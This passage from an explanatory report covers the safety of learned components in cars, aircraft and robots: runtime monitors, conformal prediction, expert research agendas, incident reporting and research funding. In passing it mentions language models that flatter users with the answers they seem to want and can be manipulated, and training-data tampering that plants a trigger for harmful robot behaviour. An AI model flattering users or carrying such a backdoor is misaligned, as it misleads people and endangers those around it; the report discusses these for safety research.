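The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the system does in response. A weak alarm may justify slowing down slightly on a quiet street, but not an emergency stop in front of a truck. *RESCUE* (2026) therefore evaluates monitors together with the interventions their alarms trigger. By that standard, a monitor that catches fewer errors could be better if it causes fewer harmful stops.

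### Prediction sets with a guarantee

A monitor can also allow for a detector's errors if it has an estimate of how wrong the detector is likely to be. Conformal prediction provides one without assuming anything about how the network works. It outputs a prediction set, which is a range of values or a group of labels that contains the truth with a stated probability. The National Academies illustrate the method with photographs of a squirrel, for which it gives sets of labels that should contain the right one 99 percent of the time.

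In the stopping example, engineers could use the method as follows:

1. They collect n calibration examples, obstacles whose true distance they know and on which they did not train the detector.
2. For each one, they calculate a score s, the number of metres by which the detector overestimated the distance.
3. They choose an acceptable error rate a and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. They take the score in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and call it q.
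5. In use, the monitor subtracts q from every distance the detector reports.

With 99 examples and an error rate of 10 percent, k is 90. If the 90th score, q, is 4 metres, the monitor treats a reported 54 metres as 50 and brakes. For a classifier, the score could be 1 minus the probability the network gave to the true label. The prediction set then contains every label whose score is at most q.

The guarantee assumes that the new example and the calibration examples were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new example's score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions in the ranking, so it falls in the first k with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − a. The guarantee no longer holds if the calibration examples came from clear days and the new example comes from a foggy one. The National Academies point out that a car can recalibrate some predictions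 in use, because it can observe where another vehicle went a few seconds later. It can't do this for a pedestrian it never detected.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee holds only on average over all situations. Suppose 1 percent of obstacles are people in dark clothes at night. A 99 percent guarantee would hold even if the prediction set were wrong for every one of them, provided it was right for everything else. Engineers can calibrate separately for a group like this, but they need enough examples from each group they calibrate for.

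The number of examples sets a hard limit. Position k can't be higher than n, because there are only n scores to choose from. This requires (n + 1)(1 − a) ≤ n, which rearranges to:

n ≥ 1/a − 1

Guaranteeing an error rate of 10 percent requires at least 9 calibration examples, and 1 percent requires at least 99. With fewer, the only set that guarantees the rate is one containing every possible value, so the monitor could not rule out any distance to the obstacle. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* had only five calibration runs on real robots, too few to set a 10 percent threshold, because the lowest error rate that five examples can support is one in six.

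For an error rate of 10⁻⁹, engineers would need at least 999,999,999 examples. Labelling them at ten seconds each would take one person about 317 years without a break. The labels would also have to be almost perfect, because with that minimum number of examples, q is the largest error in the collection. One badly mislabelled distance could make q so large that the car would never move. Conformal prediction is useful for error rates around 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, and the rest of the system has to provide the remaining safety.

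### When there is no safe stop

The Simplex guarantee holds only if the system starts in a recoverable state. If a child runs out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 metres per second, no switching rule can stop the car in time. The monitor would have had to slow the car earlier because the van was hiding part of the road. With the same brakes and delay as before, the car can stop within 10 metres only if it is travelling at no more than about 7.8 metres per second (17 mph). A monitor that enforced this limit beside every parked van would prevent some deaths, but it would also make the car very slow in a city.

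For some systems, stopping is dangerous. Suppose an aircraft is travelling at 70 metres per second during take-off, with 600 metres of runway left, and can slow at 3 metres per second squared. It needs about 817 metres to stop, so it would run off the end of the runway at 36 metres per second. Past a certain speed, the safe response to many faults is to continue the take-off, so the backup must be able to fly the aircraft. Cofer lists the decisions to reject a take-off or abandon a landing among further challenge problems in the DARPA programme.

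Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build a monitor and backup that are easier to verify than the learned component. For taxiing they could, because GPS can locate the aircraft and brakes can stop it. In city traffic, a monitor may need to recognise pedestrians and predict where they will walk to determine whether it is safe to continue, and these are the same tasks that led engineers to use learning.

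## What expert reports recommend for research

Conventional safeguards are weakest in the tasks where learning is most useful, such as recognising pedestrians. The National Academies' 2025 report contains the most detailed plan for research that might improve on them.

The National Academies, a private institution that advises the United States on science and engineering, carried out the study under a contract with Open Philanthropy, a foundation that counts the grant as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania chaired the committee, whose other members came from universities, IBM and Microsoft. According to the National Academies, the people who briefed the committee included Koopman, who later criticised Waymo's school bus record, and staff from Anthropic, DARPA and Open Philanthropy.

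The committee studied physical systems such as cars, surgical robots and the power grid, and described what was known at the end of 2024. It left out chatbots. It also left out cybersecurity and the role of the people who operate or supervise a system, because it thought each deserved its own study. Leaving out the role of people is a large omission, since inattentive supervisors contributed to the Tempe crash and many Autopilot crashes.

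Under the project terms set out in the National Academies' *Using Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Applications*, the committee could give findings and conclusions but not recommendations. It therefore lists "research gaps" and describes what "is needed", which in practice is close to a recommendation.

### Two engineering cultures

The National Academies committee's main claim is that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have to learn to work together. Machine-learning researchers mostly compete to improve one component's score on a benchmark, while safety engineers start from the harm a whole system could do and work back to the requirements each part must meet. The committee reports "minimal interaction" between the two groups and adds that some safety standards forbid certain uses of machine learning.

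The committee concludes that safe integration requires a new engineering discipline. It also wants a national effort on "embodied AI", meaning AI that acts in the physical world. This effort would be modelled on the cyber-physical systems programmes that American agencies began funding early this century, which brought computing researchers together with people who build machinery.

The committee cites no survey to support its claim that the two groups interact little, and companies such as Waymo employ both. But the Tempe crash fits the claim well. A researcher who scored only the classifier would have missed the danger of its changing labels, as would a safety engineer who assumed the labels were stable.

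### The ten research gaps

The National Academies list ten gaps and set no numerical targets for closing them. Their descriptions do imply what success would look like:

| What is missing | What would count as success |
|---|---|
| Tools for specifying and collecting training data; public benchmarks for safety-critical tasks | Engineers can write down what a data set must contain, then check that it does. Benchmarks measure harm as well as accuracy. |
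| Learning methods, and theory, for scenarios that differ in danger | Risk stays below a set limit when the mix of situations changes. |
| Ways to prevent or detect accidental correlations; explanation methods that work at scale | Irrelevant changes, such as a new background, leave the output alone, and finding exceptions takes little human labour. |
| General methods for representing and calibrating uncertainty about complex predictions | The same method works for a tumour's outline and for traffic, and a stated 99 percent is right 99 percent of the time. |
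| Verification of larger networks; evaluation of whole systems throughout their lives; metrics for specific tasks | Proofs cover changes such as bad weather, and tests show whether a system recovers from the unexpected. |

**Data and benchmarks.** Existing statistical tools can find the directions in which a set of images varies most, but they can't detect that none of the images show a wheelchair. The committee wants tools that describe variation both in the raw signal and in what the images show. It also wants benchmarks for components that few existing benchmarks cover, including "user models", which estimate what a person knows or believes about the system. Researchers can collect data for these models in "Wizard of Oz" studies, where a hidden person operates the system while the participant thinks aloud. A good user model might detect that a driver wrongly believes the car has registered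 an obstacle.

**Rare and dangerous scenarios.** The committee defines risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, and wants a component to stay below a tolerable level of risk across a whole range of conditions. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 by day and one in 100 on dark roads. Because cars go faster on those roads, count a daytime miss as 1 unit of harm and a miss in the dark as 20. If 1 percent of encounters happen in the dark, the average harm per encounter is:

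0.99 × 0.001 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.01 × 20 ≈ 0.003

In winter the share of dark encounters rises to 10 percent, and the average harm becomes:

0.90 × 0.001 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.01 × 20 ≈ 0.021

These numbers are invented, but they show why accuracy is a poor guide to risk. The detector's accuracy falls only from 99.89 to 99.81 percent, while the risk becomes seven times as high. To keep the risk below 0.005 in both seasons, developers would have to cut misses in the dark to about one in 500. Existing theory mostly assumes that the mix of situations never changes. A component trained to withstand every possible mix may become so cautious that it performs badly, so the committee suggests combining several models or switching between them as conditions change.

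**Accidental correlations.** If developers suspect that a classifier will rely on snow, they can add photographs of huskies in snow. Finding correlations that nobody suspects is harder. Researchers can display which parts of an image or which training examples led to an output. The committee compares these methods to a programmer's debugger, and they are just as laborious. At one minute each, a person would need about eight working years to check a million explanations. The committee's ultimate goal, a guarantee that everything a component has learned rests on cause and effect, is far off. The known methods often need controlled experiments, which may be impossible to run on a public road.

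**Uncertainty.** A classifier can represent uncertainty by spreading probability over a few labels, but this is much harder when forecasting where everyone near a car will go. Engineers often use a bell curve centred on the average prediction, which can be badly wrong. If a pedestrian at the kerb is equally likely to wait or walk 4 metres into the road, the curve peaks at 2 metres, where the pedestrian almost certainly won't be. The chance of an error also grows with the number of road users. If predictions for ten road users are independent and each has a correctly calibrated 99 percent chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 90 percent of the time.

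**Verification and testing.** The committee wants proofs that cover changes in conditions, such as fog, and suggests proving properties over images that a second network generates. For testing, it distinguishes reliability (performing well in expected conditions) from robustness (coping with slightly unusual ones) and resilience (coping with or recovering from the unexpected). Researchers have concentrated on the reliability of single components and largely ignored resilience. The evaluation of whole systems with learned parts is also largely unexplored.

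### A catalogue of scenarios

The committee's proposed change of method, scenario-driven development, would replace one large pool of training data with data engineered for each situation. In the version the National Academies describe, developers would work roughly as follows:

1. They divide the operational domain into a catalogue of scenarios, such as turning right across a crosswalk in rain with parked cars nearby. The catalogue includes deliberate attacks.
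2. They decide how accurate each learned component must be in each scenario, with stricter limits where an error would do more harm.
3. They collect a small sample, train on it, and estimate from the results how much data each target requires.
4. They give each learned component its own novelty detector, and build a separate detector for leaving the operational domain.
5. An independent team writes its own data requirements, collects its own test data and checks every scenario separately.

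The third step relies on the learning curve, which plots accuracy against the amount of training data. Suppose a detector trained on 10,000 images makes errors in 4 percent of cases, and its error rate halves whenever the data quadruple. Developers then need 160,000 images to reach 1 percent and 16 million to reach 0.1 percent. At some point, accepting the errors and adding radar or a lower speed limit costs less than collecting more data, and the committee expects designers to make that trade-off explicitly.

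A detector that recognizes when a system has left its operational domain needs examples from outside that domain. For a car restricted to dry freeways in daylight, developers would collect images of dusk, drizzle and ordinary streets, so that the examples "surround" the permitted conditions. The detector then has to catch nearly every departure without raising too many false alarms, a tradeoff Tesla also faces with its camera degradation detector.

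Independent testing is ordinary practice in safety engineering. The committee adds that the testers should also decide independently which data matter. It suggests having several teams write requirements separately and treating agreement between them as a sign that the requirements are valid. Agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the teams will all leave out a situation that none of them has ever seen, such as a highway patrol traffic break.

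The catalogue would also take a lot of work. Ten conditions with five settings each already give almost 10 million combinations, so developers would have to group them into scenarios. Even with only 500 scenarios, they would need 3,000 error-free test cases in each to show an error rate below one in 1,000 under the 3/n rule, or 1.5 million cases altogether. The committee calls for an "exhaustive" catalogue but doesn't say how developers would know that theirs was complete.

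Tests of the domain detector, like those of novelty detectors, are valid only if the test cases represent what the system will encounter later. The National Academies accept that developers cannot check this before deployment.

This admission limits the claims any safety case can support when a system enters service. The committee proposes an "outer loop" of collecting novel cases and retraining, but someone has to notice each novel case first, and people on the road bear the risk until then.

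### Incidents, openness and training

The National Academies want manufacturers to show that a system is safe before it goes into broad use, rather than have investigators examine its safety after accidents. For cars, they propose something like a driving test under varied light and weather. Experts would keep changing the test so that manufacturers could not tune their systems to it. Test tracks can cover only a few conditions, so most testing would be done in simulation, and the tracks would be used to check that the simulation is realistic. A simulated radar, for example, should produce the same false objects from reflections as a real one. A UN regulation on automatic lane keeping already sets scenarios that a car must pass for approval.

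After deployment, companies would have to report crashes and near misses to an independent, publicly funded body. This body would analyse the causes and regularly publish safety results, much as testers publish crash ratings. A separate process would enforce upgrades that remove the known causes. Near misses are more common than crashes, so they reveal patterns sooner. For example, a Waymo car that passes a stopped school bus shows the same fault whether or not it injures a child.

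The proposal covers incidents "caused by misinterpretation of the actual environment", but a company often doesn't know the cause when it has to decide whether to report. Waymo, for example, could not settle on a single cause when its cars entered closed freeway lanes. A rule based on what happened, such as passing an extended stop arm, would be easier to enforce and harder to evade.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine incident reporting systems in safety-critical industries and identifies seven design choices. The committee settles several of them, including who receives the reports and whether reporting is compulsory, but leaves open whether staff could report anonymously. Anonymity matters if a company would rather not know about its near misses.

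The committee also asks companies to disclose the sources of their training data and to share more of their data sets, software or models. Outsiders could then look for gaps, but attackers could use the same information. The researchers who put stickers on stop signs had full access to the networks they fooled, while similar attacks on production cars with secret software mostly failed. The committee doesn't weigh this risk because it left security out of its scope. Giving a regulator or an accredited laboratory access would provide much of the benefit with less risk.

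The committee wants graduate courses that combine machine learning with safety engineering, and regulators who understand both. It also wants the public to be taught about the technology's limits, so that people do not trust it too much.

### How the other reports differ

The Air Force asked the National Academies for advice on how to test AI. The resulting report, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), found that the Air Force mostly improvised its AI testing project by project, and recommended that it appoint a senior official with authority over that testing.

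Both committees want testing to continue after deployment. They also describe similar problems with requirements at the start of the process. The 2023 committee said testers did not know what requirements to test against when a system's behaviour changes with its data, and the 2025 committee said training examples had taken the place of requirements.

The 2023 and 2025 reports differ most on how humans and AI work together. The 2023 committee regarded this as one of the dominant themes of its study and recommended measuring it from design through to service. The 2025 committee put it out of scope, so anyone using the 2025 agenda for a human-supervised system like Tesla's or Maven's also needs the 2023 report.

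The 2023 committee warned that the Air Force would fall behind if it stayed "frozen in place", and saw better testing as a way to field AI sooner. The 2025 committee is more concerned about companies that deploy systems before showing they are safe. Both can be right, because an air force can struggle to adopt new software while a start-up puts it on public roads too soon.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) supports a programme on the safety of learned components. In February 2025 its grant holders met other researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, and *Science of Safe AI* (2025) reports their conclusions. They agree with the Academies on the need for realistic benchmarks, better measures of uncertainty and closer work between machine learning and verification. This agreement is not independent confirmation, because Open Philanthropy was a partner in the NSF programme and Pappas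 took part in the workshop.

The Academies combine probability and severity into one measure of risk, but the workshop report notes that safety can involve several goals that conflict or cannot be compared, so one number is not enough to assess it. For instance, a robotaxi that stops whenever it is unsure protects the pedestrian ahead but may block an ambulance. Workshop participants also warned that planning for exaggerated worst cases could make systems so cautious that they become less safe, and that designers must assume users will make errors and use systems in unintended ways.

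The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers the most capable general-purpose AI. More than 100 experts contributed to it, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* lists reliability failures and misuse for cyberattacks among the growing risks. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report makes no specific policy recommendations.

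The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may lock in ineffective measures if they act early and leave people exposed to harm if they wait for proof. The dilemma is easier in one way for physical systems, because crashes and near misses can be counted. The Academies' reporting scheme would give governments some of the evidence they would otherwise have to wait for.

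### Do general-purpose models belong in these systems?

The National Academies acknowledge that large models trained on very broad data could help a car or robot in a situation its designers never thought of. They also see a use for language models in translating written requirements into a form that a verifier can check. But they judged that such models fell short of safety standards. The models produced made-up facts, could be manipulated, and sometimes gave users the answers they seemed to want.

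The committee's more lasting objection is that nobody can list the conditions that a model trained on much of the internet was trained for, as engineers can at least try to do for a stop-sign detector. Nobody can therefore say when such a model is operating outside those conditions. The committee also considers it infeasible to scale existing verification methods to these models. It proposes "trust but verify", but doesn't explain in detail what would replace a proof.

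Participants in the NSF workshop shared the concern but gave these models a larger place in their research plans. *Science of Safe AI* suggests building formal checks into AI agents and using language models to write requirements or invent test scenarios. It also identifies attacks that need more study, such as tampering with a robot's training data so that a special signal later triggers harmful behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is entirely about general-purpose models, but it does not offer guidance on whether such a model should steer a car.

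General-purpose models have improved a lot since the end of 2024, so the committee's judgement of their performance is out of date. Its objections about scope and verification still apply, because a more accurate model can have limits that nobody knows. For now, such models are best used in design and testing, where engineers have time to check their output, or with an independent monitor. A model that proposes 1,000 unusual scenarios to a test team is useful even if 900 are worthless, but a model that controls the brakes has to be right far more often.

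### Priorities, and progress since 2024

The National Academies asked the committee what investments in research were needed. The agenda doesn't rank the ten gaps, estimate how long each would take to close, or identify which depend on others, so it gives little guidance to a funder who can pay for work on only two of them.

The accidents and recalls suggest that research should start by evaluating whole systems, because the Tempe crash and Waymo's school bus fault both arose from the way parts interacted. Uncertainty estimation would come second, since a car that could detect when glare had impaired its view could slow down or warn the driver. Verification of large perception networks can wait. It is valuable for controllers with a few physical inputs, but verifying that a network detects pedestrians would require someone to define a pedestrian, however fast the verifier is.

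Work since 2024 has narrowed several gaps without closing any of these:

- **Data requirements.** ISO/PAS 8800 gives carmakers a process for specifying learned components, and Hawkins has worked through it for a traffic sign detector. Neither can establish that a data set covers every important condition.
- **Benchmarks.** Chang and colleagues score language models for air traffic control with heavier penalties for dangerous misreadings, which is close to what the committee wants, but for one narrow task.
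- **Accidental correlations.** Shaya's tests exposed a radar classifier's reliance on background, but hiding the background only partly cured it.
- **Uncertainty.** The lidar monitor built by Yatbaz and colleagues can warn of missed objects, but only with a great many false alarms.
- **Verification.** Verifiers have proved some properties over generated scenes, as the committee proposed, but only for small pictures.
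- **Evaluation.** Project Bluebird's exam for air traffic agents covers most of a controller's job. Road vehicles have no public equivalent of that depth.

### Is experience a better teacher than theory?

A developer could object that research agendas like this one matter less than time on the road. Nobody predicted Waymo's school bus fault, and people found it by watching the cars. The committee's admission that some assumptions can't be checked before deployment supports the objection, because those assumptions can only be tested once the system is in use. Aviation also became safe partly through the investigation of one crash after another.

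Experience is the best way to discover situations that nobody has imagined, but a much worse way to confirm that a problem has been fixed. Waymo's cars, for instance, kept entering closed lanes after an update meant to prevent it. Fleet data is also of little use for studying rare events unless someone has labelled them, as Tesla found with its crashes in poor visibility. Learning from experience therefore requires several things on the committee's list, including near-miss reports, scenario categories for counting them, and a way to tell whether a retrained component has improved. With better theory, fewer problems would be discovered only after someone is injured.

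Developers would still need hand-built catalogues for testing even if larger models made them unnecessary for training. A developer who claims that a model can handle almost everything still has to show how it performs in specific cases, such as when a child steps out from behind a bus. Another objection to catalogues is that a network that has seen almost everything has few gaps left. The National Academies treat it as an open question how far training on huge collections of unrelated images would reduce the risk of missing something novel. There is little evidence against the objection so far. Shaya's pretrained radar model did no better than an ordinary one in new places, but 180,000 images is a small collection by current standards.

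Requiring proof before broad use could also lead to avoidable deaths if a new system is already safer than human drivers. But since the requirement applies only to broad use, a company could still begin with a few cars, low speeds and well-understood streets, and expand as evidence accumulated for each scenario. That would delay some of the benefit but limit how many people an undiscovered fault could affect.

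## Funding for safety research: what reports ask for and what has been paid

The National Academies identified ten research gaps in 2025 but did not estimate the cost of closing any of them. The report's summary, research agenda and policy chapter mention no sums of money, although the test sites, simulations and publicly funded incident-analysis body that the committee proposed would need large budgets.

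### A request for $1.5 billion

In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, Carchidi (2026) recommends that the US federal government spend about $1.5 billion over five years on "neuro-symbolic" AI for safety-critical uses. Carchidi is a defence industry analyst writing for the New Lines Institute, a US think tank. Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit rules or logic. In a car, for example, a network might recognise a school bus and its extended stop arm, and a written rule would then keep the car still until the arm folds back.

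Spending would start at $200 million and rise every year. At a constant growth rate, it would have to rise by about 20 percent a year, reaching roughly $420 million in the fifth year. Private partners' contributions would be additional. Carchidi also wants NSF to set up an institute for one application of neuro-symbolic AI, at $80 million to $100 million over five years. That is four or five times the usual amount. NSF put $140 million into seven AI institutes that it announced together, or $20 million each.

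The case for funding is that neural networks keep scoring higher on benchmarks without any guarantee of how they will perform in use. A safety-critical component must be accurate and must always give the same output for the same input. Carchidi doubts that machine learning alone will meet these requirements. He cites the researcher Mary Cummings, who argues that generative AI went from the laboratory to mass use without the middle stages of development, in which engineers test a technology in increasingly realistic conditions. Military drones, by contrast, had 30 years of research and development.

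Neuro-symbolic AI is unproven, and Carchidi admits that it could fail, but he argues that neural networks were also a long shot when NSF was funding physicist John Hopfield's work in the 1980s. He adds that companies already spend enormous sums on machine learning, so public money for an alternative would be a hedge and would take little or nothing away from machine learning.

This is a good argument for funding some neuro-symbolic research, but a weaker one for spending all $1.5 billion on it. A government that wants to hedge would also fund better uncertainty estimates, runtime monitors and test methods, which are useful whichever kind of AI is used. Explicit rules also have a mixed record. Uber's software assumed that bicycles follow lanes, and Waymo's cars drove past children because of a preference for not blocking buses, which was probably a written rule. Engineers can find and fix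 such a rule more easily than a fault in a network, but a rule about stop arms doesn't help if the network fails to detect the arm.

Carchidi also overstates the case against current systems when he writes that even the most capable models cannot be trusted to operate safely without human supervision. Waymo's cars have no driver, and the company's injury figures, despite their limits, are evidence against such a broad claim.

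He leaves some room for other methods. Researchers would not have to call their work neuro-symbolic if they designed it for safety-critical uses and avoided "excessive reliance on data-driven techniques". It would be better to drop the second condition and judge proposals on the evidence of safety they promise.

The US military is already trying the approach at a smaller scale. DARPA's Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning programme pays several teams to build hybrid systems, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA launches ANSR program*. A newer DARPA call, CLARA, offers up to $2 million per project for combining machine learning with automated reasoning, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*. Results from these programmes would help funders judge, at little extra cost, whether a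 much larger one makes sense.

### The $32 billion that never came

In its final report of March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body created by Congress, proposed that Congress double federal spending on non-defence AI research every year, from $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026. Safety research was only part of what this money would cover.

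Spending stayed far below what the commission requested. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised large increases for NSF, but an authorisation only sets a ceiling, and Congress later provided far less. NSF's entire budget for 2026 is about $8.75 billion, roughly a quarter of what the commission wanted for AI alone. Carchidi's request is modest by comparison, but the commission's experience is a reason to treat any requested sum more as a statement of priorities than as a forecast of spending.

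### What NSF paid for

The clearest example of public money for the problems in Tempe and Austin is NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. The call for proposals, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million in total, half in each of the fiscal years 2023 and 2024. NSF planned up to nine awards a year:

- up to five "Foundation" projects, with at most $800,000 each over three years
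- up to four "Synergy" projects, with at most $1.5 million each over four years

Nine awards at the maximum size would cost exactly $10 million.

Open Philanthropy, a private funder, gave NSF $5 million to pass on to researchers, a quarter of the planned total. NSF also named Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy, as a partner. To limit conflicts of interest, NSF barred employees of both organizations from taking part in proposals, even unpaid.

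Applicants had to explain in plain English what "safe" would mean for the complete system, state the conditions under which it would hold, and propose a way to measure how far the system achieved it. A team working on a delivery robot might claim that the robot never exceeds walking pace within a metre of a pedestrian, provided the pavement is dry and its lidar works, and would then have to show how it planned to test that claim. Synergy projects had to include experiments on an actual system with learned components, and NSF returned unread any Synergy proposal that lacked a plan for them.

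NSF excluded projects that would improve safety only by raising accuracy. That rule fits the evidence from Tempe, where a classifier could have scored well and still made the tracker useless. NSF also excluded research on defending systems against attackers, so the programme could not fund work on altered road signs.

In autumn 2023 NSF announced the first awards, $10.9 million for 11 projects, or just under $1 million each. Several address problems that the accidents exposed:

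| Lead university | Project |
|---|---|
| Princeton | A supervisor that watches a self-driving car or home robot and intervenes when necessary |
| Illinois | A version of the Simplex architecture that uses data to adapt to unexpected changes and unknown obstacles |
| Virginia | Rare but realistic scenarios that make self-driving software fail, followed by repairs to the software |
| Wisconsin | Learning methods that detect data unlike the training data |
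| Virginia Tech | Stress tests for learned components in power systems |
| Pennsylvania | Reinforcement learning with mathematical guarantees of safety |

Two of the 11 projects concern generative AI, and the University of Pennsylvania leads a second project that is not in the table. None of NSF's short descriptions mentions building a public benchmark, although the National Academies found that few public data sets exist for safety-critical applications and that these cover very few of the applications. University researchers find building a data set less attractive than developing a new method, but a data set may help more people.

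It is too early to judge the results, because some four-year projects from the first round will run into 2027 and those from the second into 2028. Grant holders presented their work at the Pennsylvania workshop, but its report mostly sets out further research questions. NSF said it would consider the programme a success if developers could explain why their systems were safe in unpredictable surroundings and support the explanation with rigorous evidence. That depends on companies adopting the methods, which can't be judged from a list of publications.

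There may be no third round. The programme's page, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, now gives its status as "Archived", although existing grants can continue.

Open Philanthropy also gave the National Academies $309,441 for work on machine learning in safety-critical settings, and it paid for the 2025 study. One foundation therefore supported both the study of which research was needed and a large programme of such research. This does not make the committee's conclusions wrong, and the National Academies put the study through independent peer review. However, the field is small and could lose much of its funding if this one donor changed its priorities.

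### DARPA's Assured Autonomy

DARPA announced its Assured Autonomy programme in August 2017 to find ways of guaranteeing the safety of vehicles and drones that learn (DARPA 2017). It was planned to run in three phases until 2022, according to C4ISRNET's *DARPA wants self piloted vehicles to drive smarter* (2017). The programme's manager, Sandeep Neema, gave the example of a ship that steers itself across the open ocean. A safeguard around the learning algorithm would keep the algorithm's decisions within limits, and a verifier would determine whether the ship could still collide with another. The tests of monitors around TaxiNet came out of this work, and the National Academies credit the programme with a "pivotal role" in the verification of systems that use machine learning.

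It is hard to establish how much DARPA's Assured Autonomy program cost. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) gives totals for a much broader project, Artificial Intelligence and Human-Machine Symbiosis: $69.2 million in 2018, $96.9 million in 2019 and $161.2 million requested for 2020. These sums cover work such as understanding human speech, so they indicate the scale of DARPA's AI research at the time rather than the budget of Assured Autonomy.

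### Britain's change of plan

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, has put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme (ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*). At $1.30 to the pound, that is about $77 million, nearly four times the funding of the NSF programme. Safeguarded AI began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027.

The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper". An AI system would propose an action, such as a new setting for a power grid, along with a proof that the action met a written safety specification in a mathematical model of the grid. The gatekeeper would allow the action only if the proof was valid. ARIA set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning this required. Other teams would apply the method to energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

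In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the £18 million award shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, who then ran the programme, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought many of the abilities ARIA had planned to pay for would "come online soon by default". The money went instead to software tools that let AI systems write and check proofs.

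ARIA also dropped a planned second call for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Existing projects on physical systems continue to their scheduled end. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann also attributes the new direction to countries having become less likely to agree soon on requiring gatekeepers. According to the latest version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the open call is for teams that build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team then attacks the software.

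The reasoning about the £18 million has held up well so far. For instance, Claude wrote most of the verifier that came second in the 2026 verification contest. ARIA was right to stop, because a public funder wastes its money when it pays for something AI companies are about to produce anyway.

The loss for physical systems is more serious. Better firewalls could protect power stations and air traffic control centres, both of which Dalrymple mentions, from intruders, but they would not help a car that mistakes a coned-off lane for an open one. Some of the work on tools may still help learned controllers. Ammann describes "neural certificates", which can work by assigning a number to every state of a system. If a checker can show that the number always falls as the system runs, and that every dangerous state has a higher number than the starting states, the system can never reach a dangerous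 state. AI finds a suitable certificate, which is the hard part, and a small trusted program checks it. But this requires a mathematical model of the system, and nobody has one for everything a camera might see on a street.

### Federal budgets in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the White House proposed cutting NSF's 2026 budget by more than half, to about $3.9 billion. Congress refused, and in January 2026 it approved $8.75 billion, slightly less than the year before. Researchers still spent much of a year not knowing whether NSF would keep most of its money. This kind of uncertainty particularly hurts projects that need several years to collect data or build a test site.

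The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) is more favourable to safety research than the proposed cuts suggest. It calls for a DARPA-led programme, with NSF and the Commerce Department, on understanding and controlling AI systems and making them robust against attack. The research on attacks would cover topics that NSF's programme excluded. The plan also calls for sites to test AI in realistic conditions, in transport and other fields. However, it specifies no amounts for these proposals and does not itself fund them.

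Safe Learning-Enabled Systems cost $10 million a year, about a tenth of one percent of NSF's budget. NSF could have afforded to continue it even with a much smaller budget.

### How this compares with spending on the machines

Companies and armed forces spend far more on building autonomous machines than is spent on safety research. General Motors put more than $10 billion into its robotaxi company, Cruise, before giving up the business in December 2024. Waymo raised $16 billion in a funding round in February 2026.

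| Item | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million, two yearly calls | Research grants, a quarter of it private money |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million, 2024 to 2027 | Proof tools and applications, now mostly cybersecurity |
| Carchidi's proposal | $1.5 billion over five years, requested | Neuro-symbolic research, without private contributions |
| Cruise | Over $10 billion, 2016 to 2024 | Development, vehicles, staff and running the service |
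| Waymo's 2026 round | $16 billion | Money raised for the whole business, to be spent over several years |
| Pentagon budget for 2027 | $54 billion for one year, requested | Autonomous machines and ones that people steer remotely |

General Motors' spending on Cruise alone was about 500 times the NSF programme's funding. This ratio understates the money spent on safety, because a large part of a robotaxi company's work is making the car safe. Waymo's simulations, test drives and remote assistance all count as development. The Pentagon's figure also includes hardware, some of which may contain no learned component.

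The table shows how little money goes to safety research that everyone can use. Waymo can choose whether to publish its methods, so rivals and regulators cannot count on seeing them.

### Who should pay?

*Science of Safe AI*, the workshop's report, makes the common argument that governments should fund safety research at universities because safety is hard to turn into profit and companies therefore give it a lower priority. This is too strong as a general claim about companies, since an unsafe robotaxi can end the business, as happened to Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. The argument is much more convincing for tools and data that a company would have to share with its competitors.

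At an invented price of $5 each, the 1.5 million labelled test cases for a catalogue of 500 driving scenarios would cost $7.5 million, most of a year's budget for the NSF programme. Ten manufacturers collecting their own would spend $75 million in total, and nobody could compare their results. A shared collection would cost a tenth as much and let regulators put every car through the same test. Its drawbacks are that cars carry different sensors in different places, and that whoever ran it would need money every year to replace cases that manufacturers had tuned their systems to.

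One argument for making manufacturers pay for safety research is fairness, since they earn the profits while other people on the road carry much of the risk. Carchidi quotes Cummings's complaint that when states allow pilot services, "the public bears the brunt of testing". Manufacturers also know their own systems best, and ARIA's cancelled award shows that a public programme can fall behind private research in less than two years.

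Liability is one way to make companies pay for safety. Suppose a fault will seriously injure two people a year, and a court would award each of them $5 million. A company that expects to pay $10 million a year would spend $3 million a year on a fix. But if only one victim in five can prove that the product was defective, the expected liability falls to $2 million a year, which is less than the fix costs.

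Liability is hard to prove with learned components because investigators often can't tell which part failed, and a manufacturer can blame a driver who looked away. Liability also does little about near misses. Waymo's school bus incidents were clearly dangerous, but the company reported no collisions, so no one had an injury to sue over.

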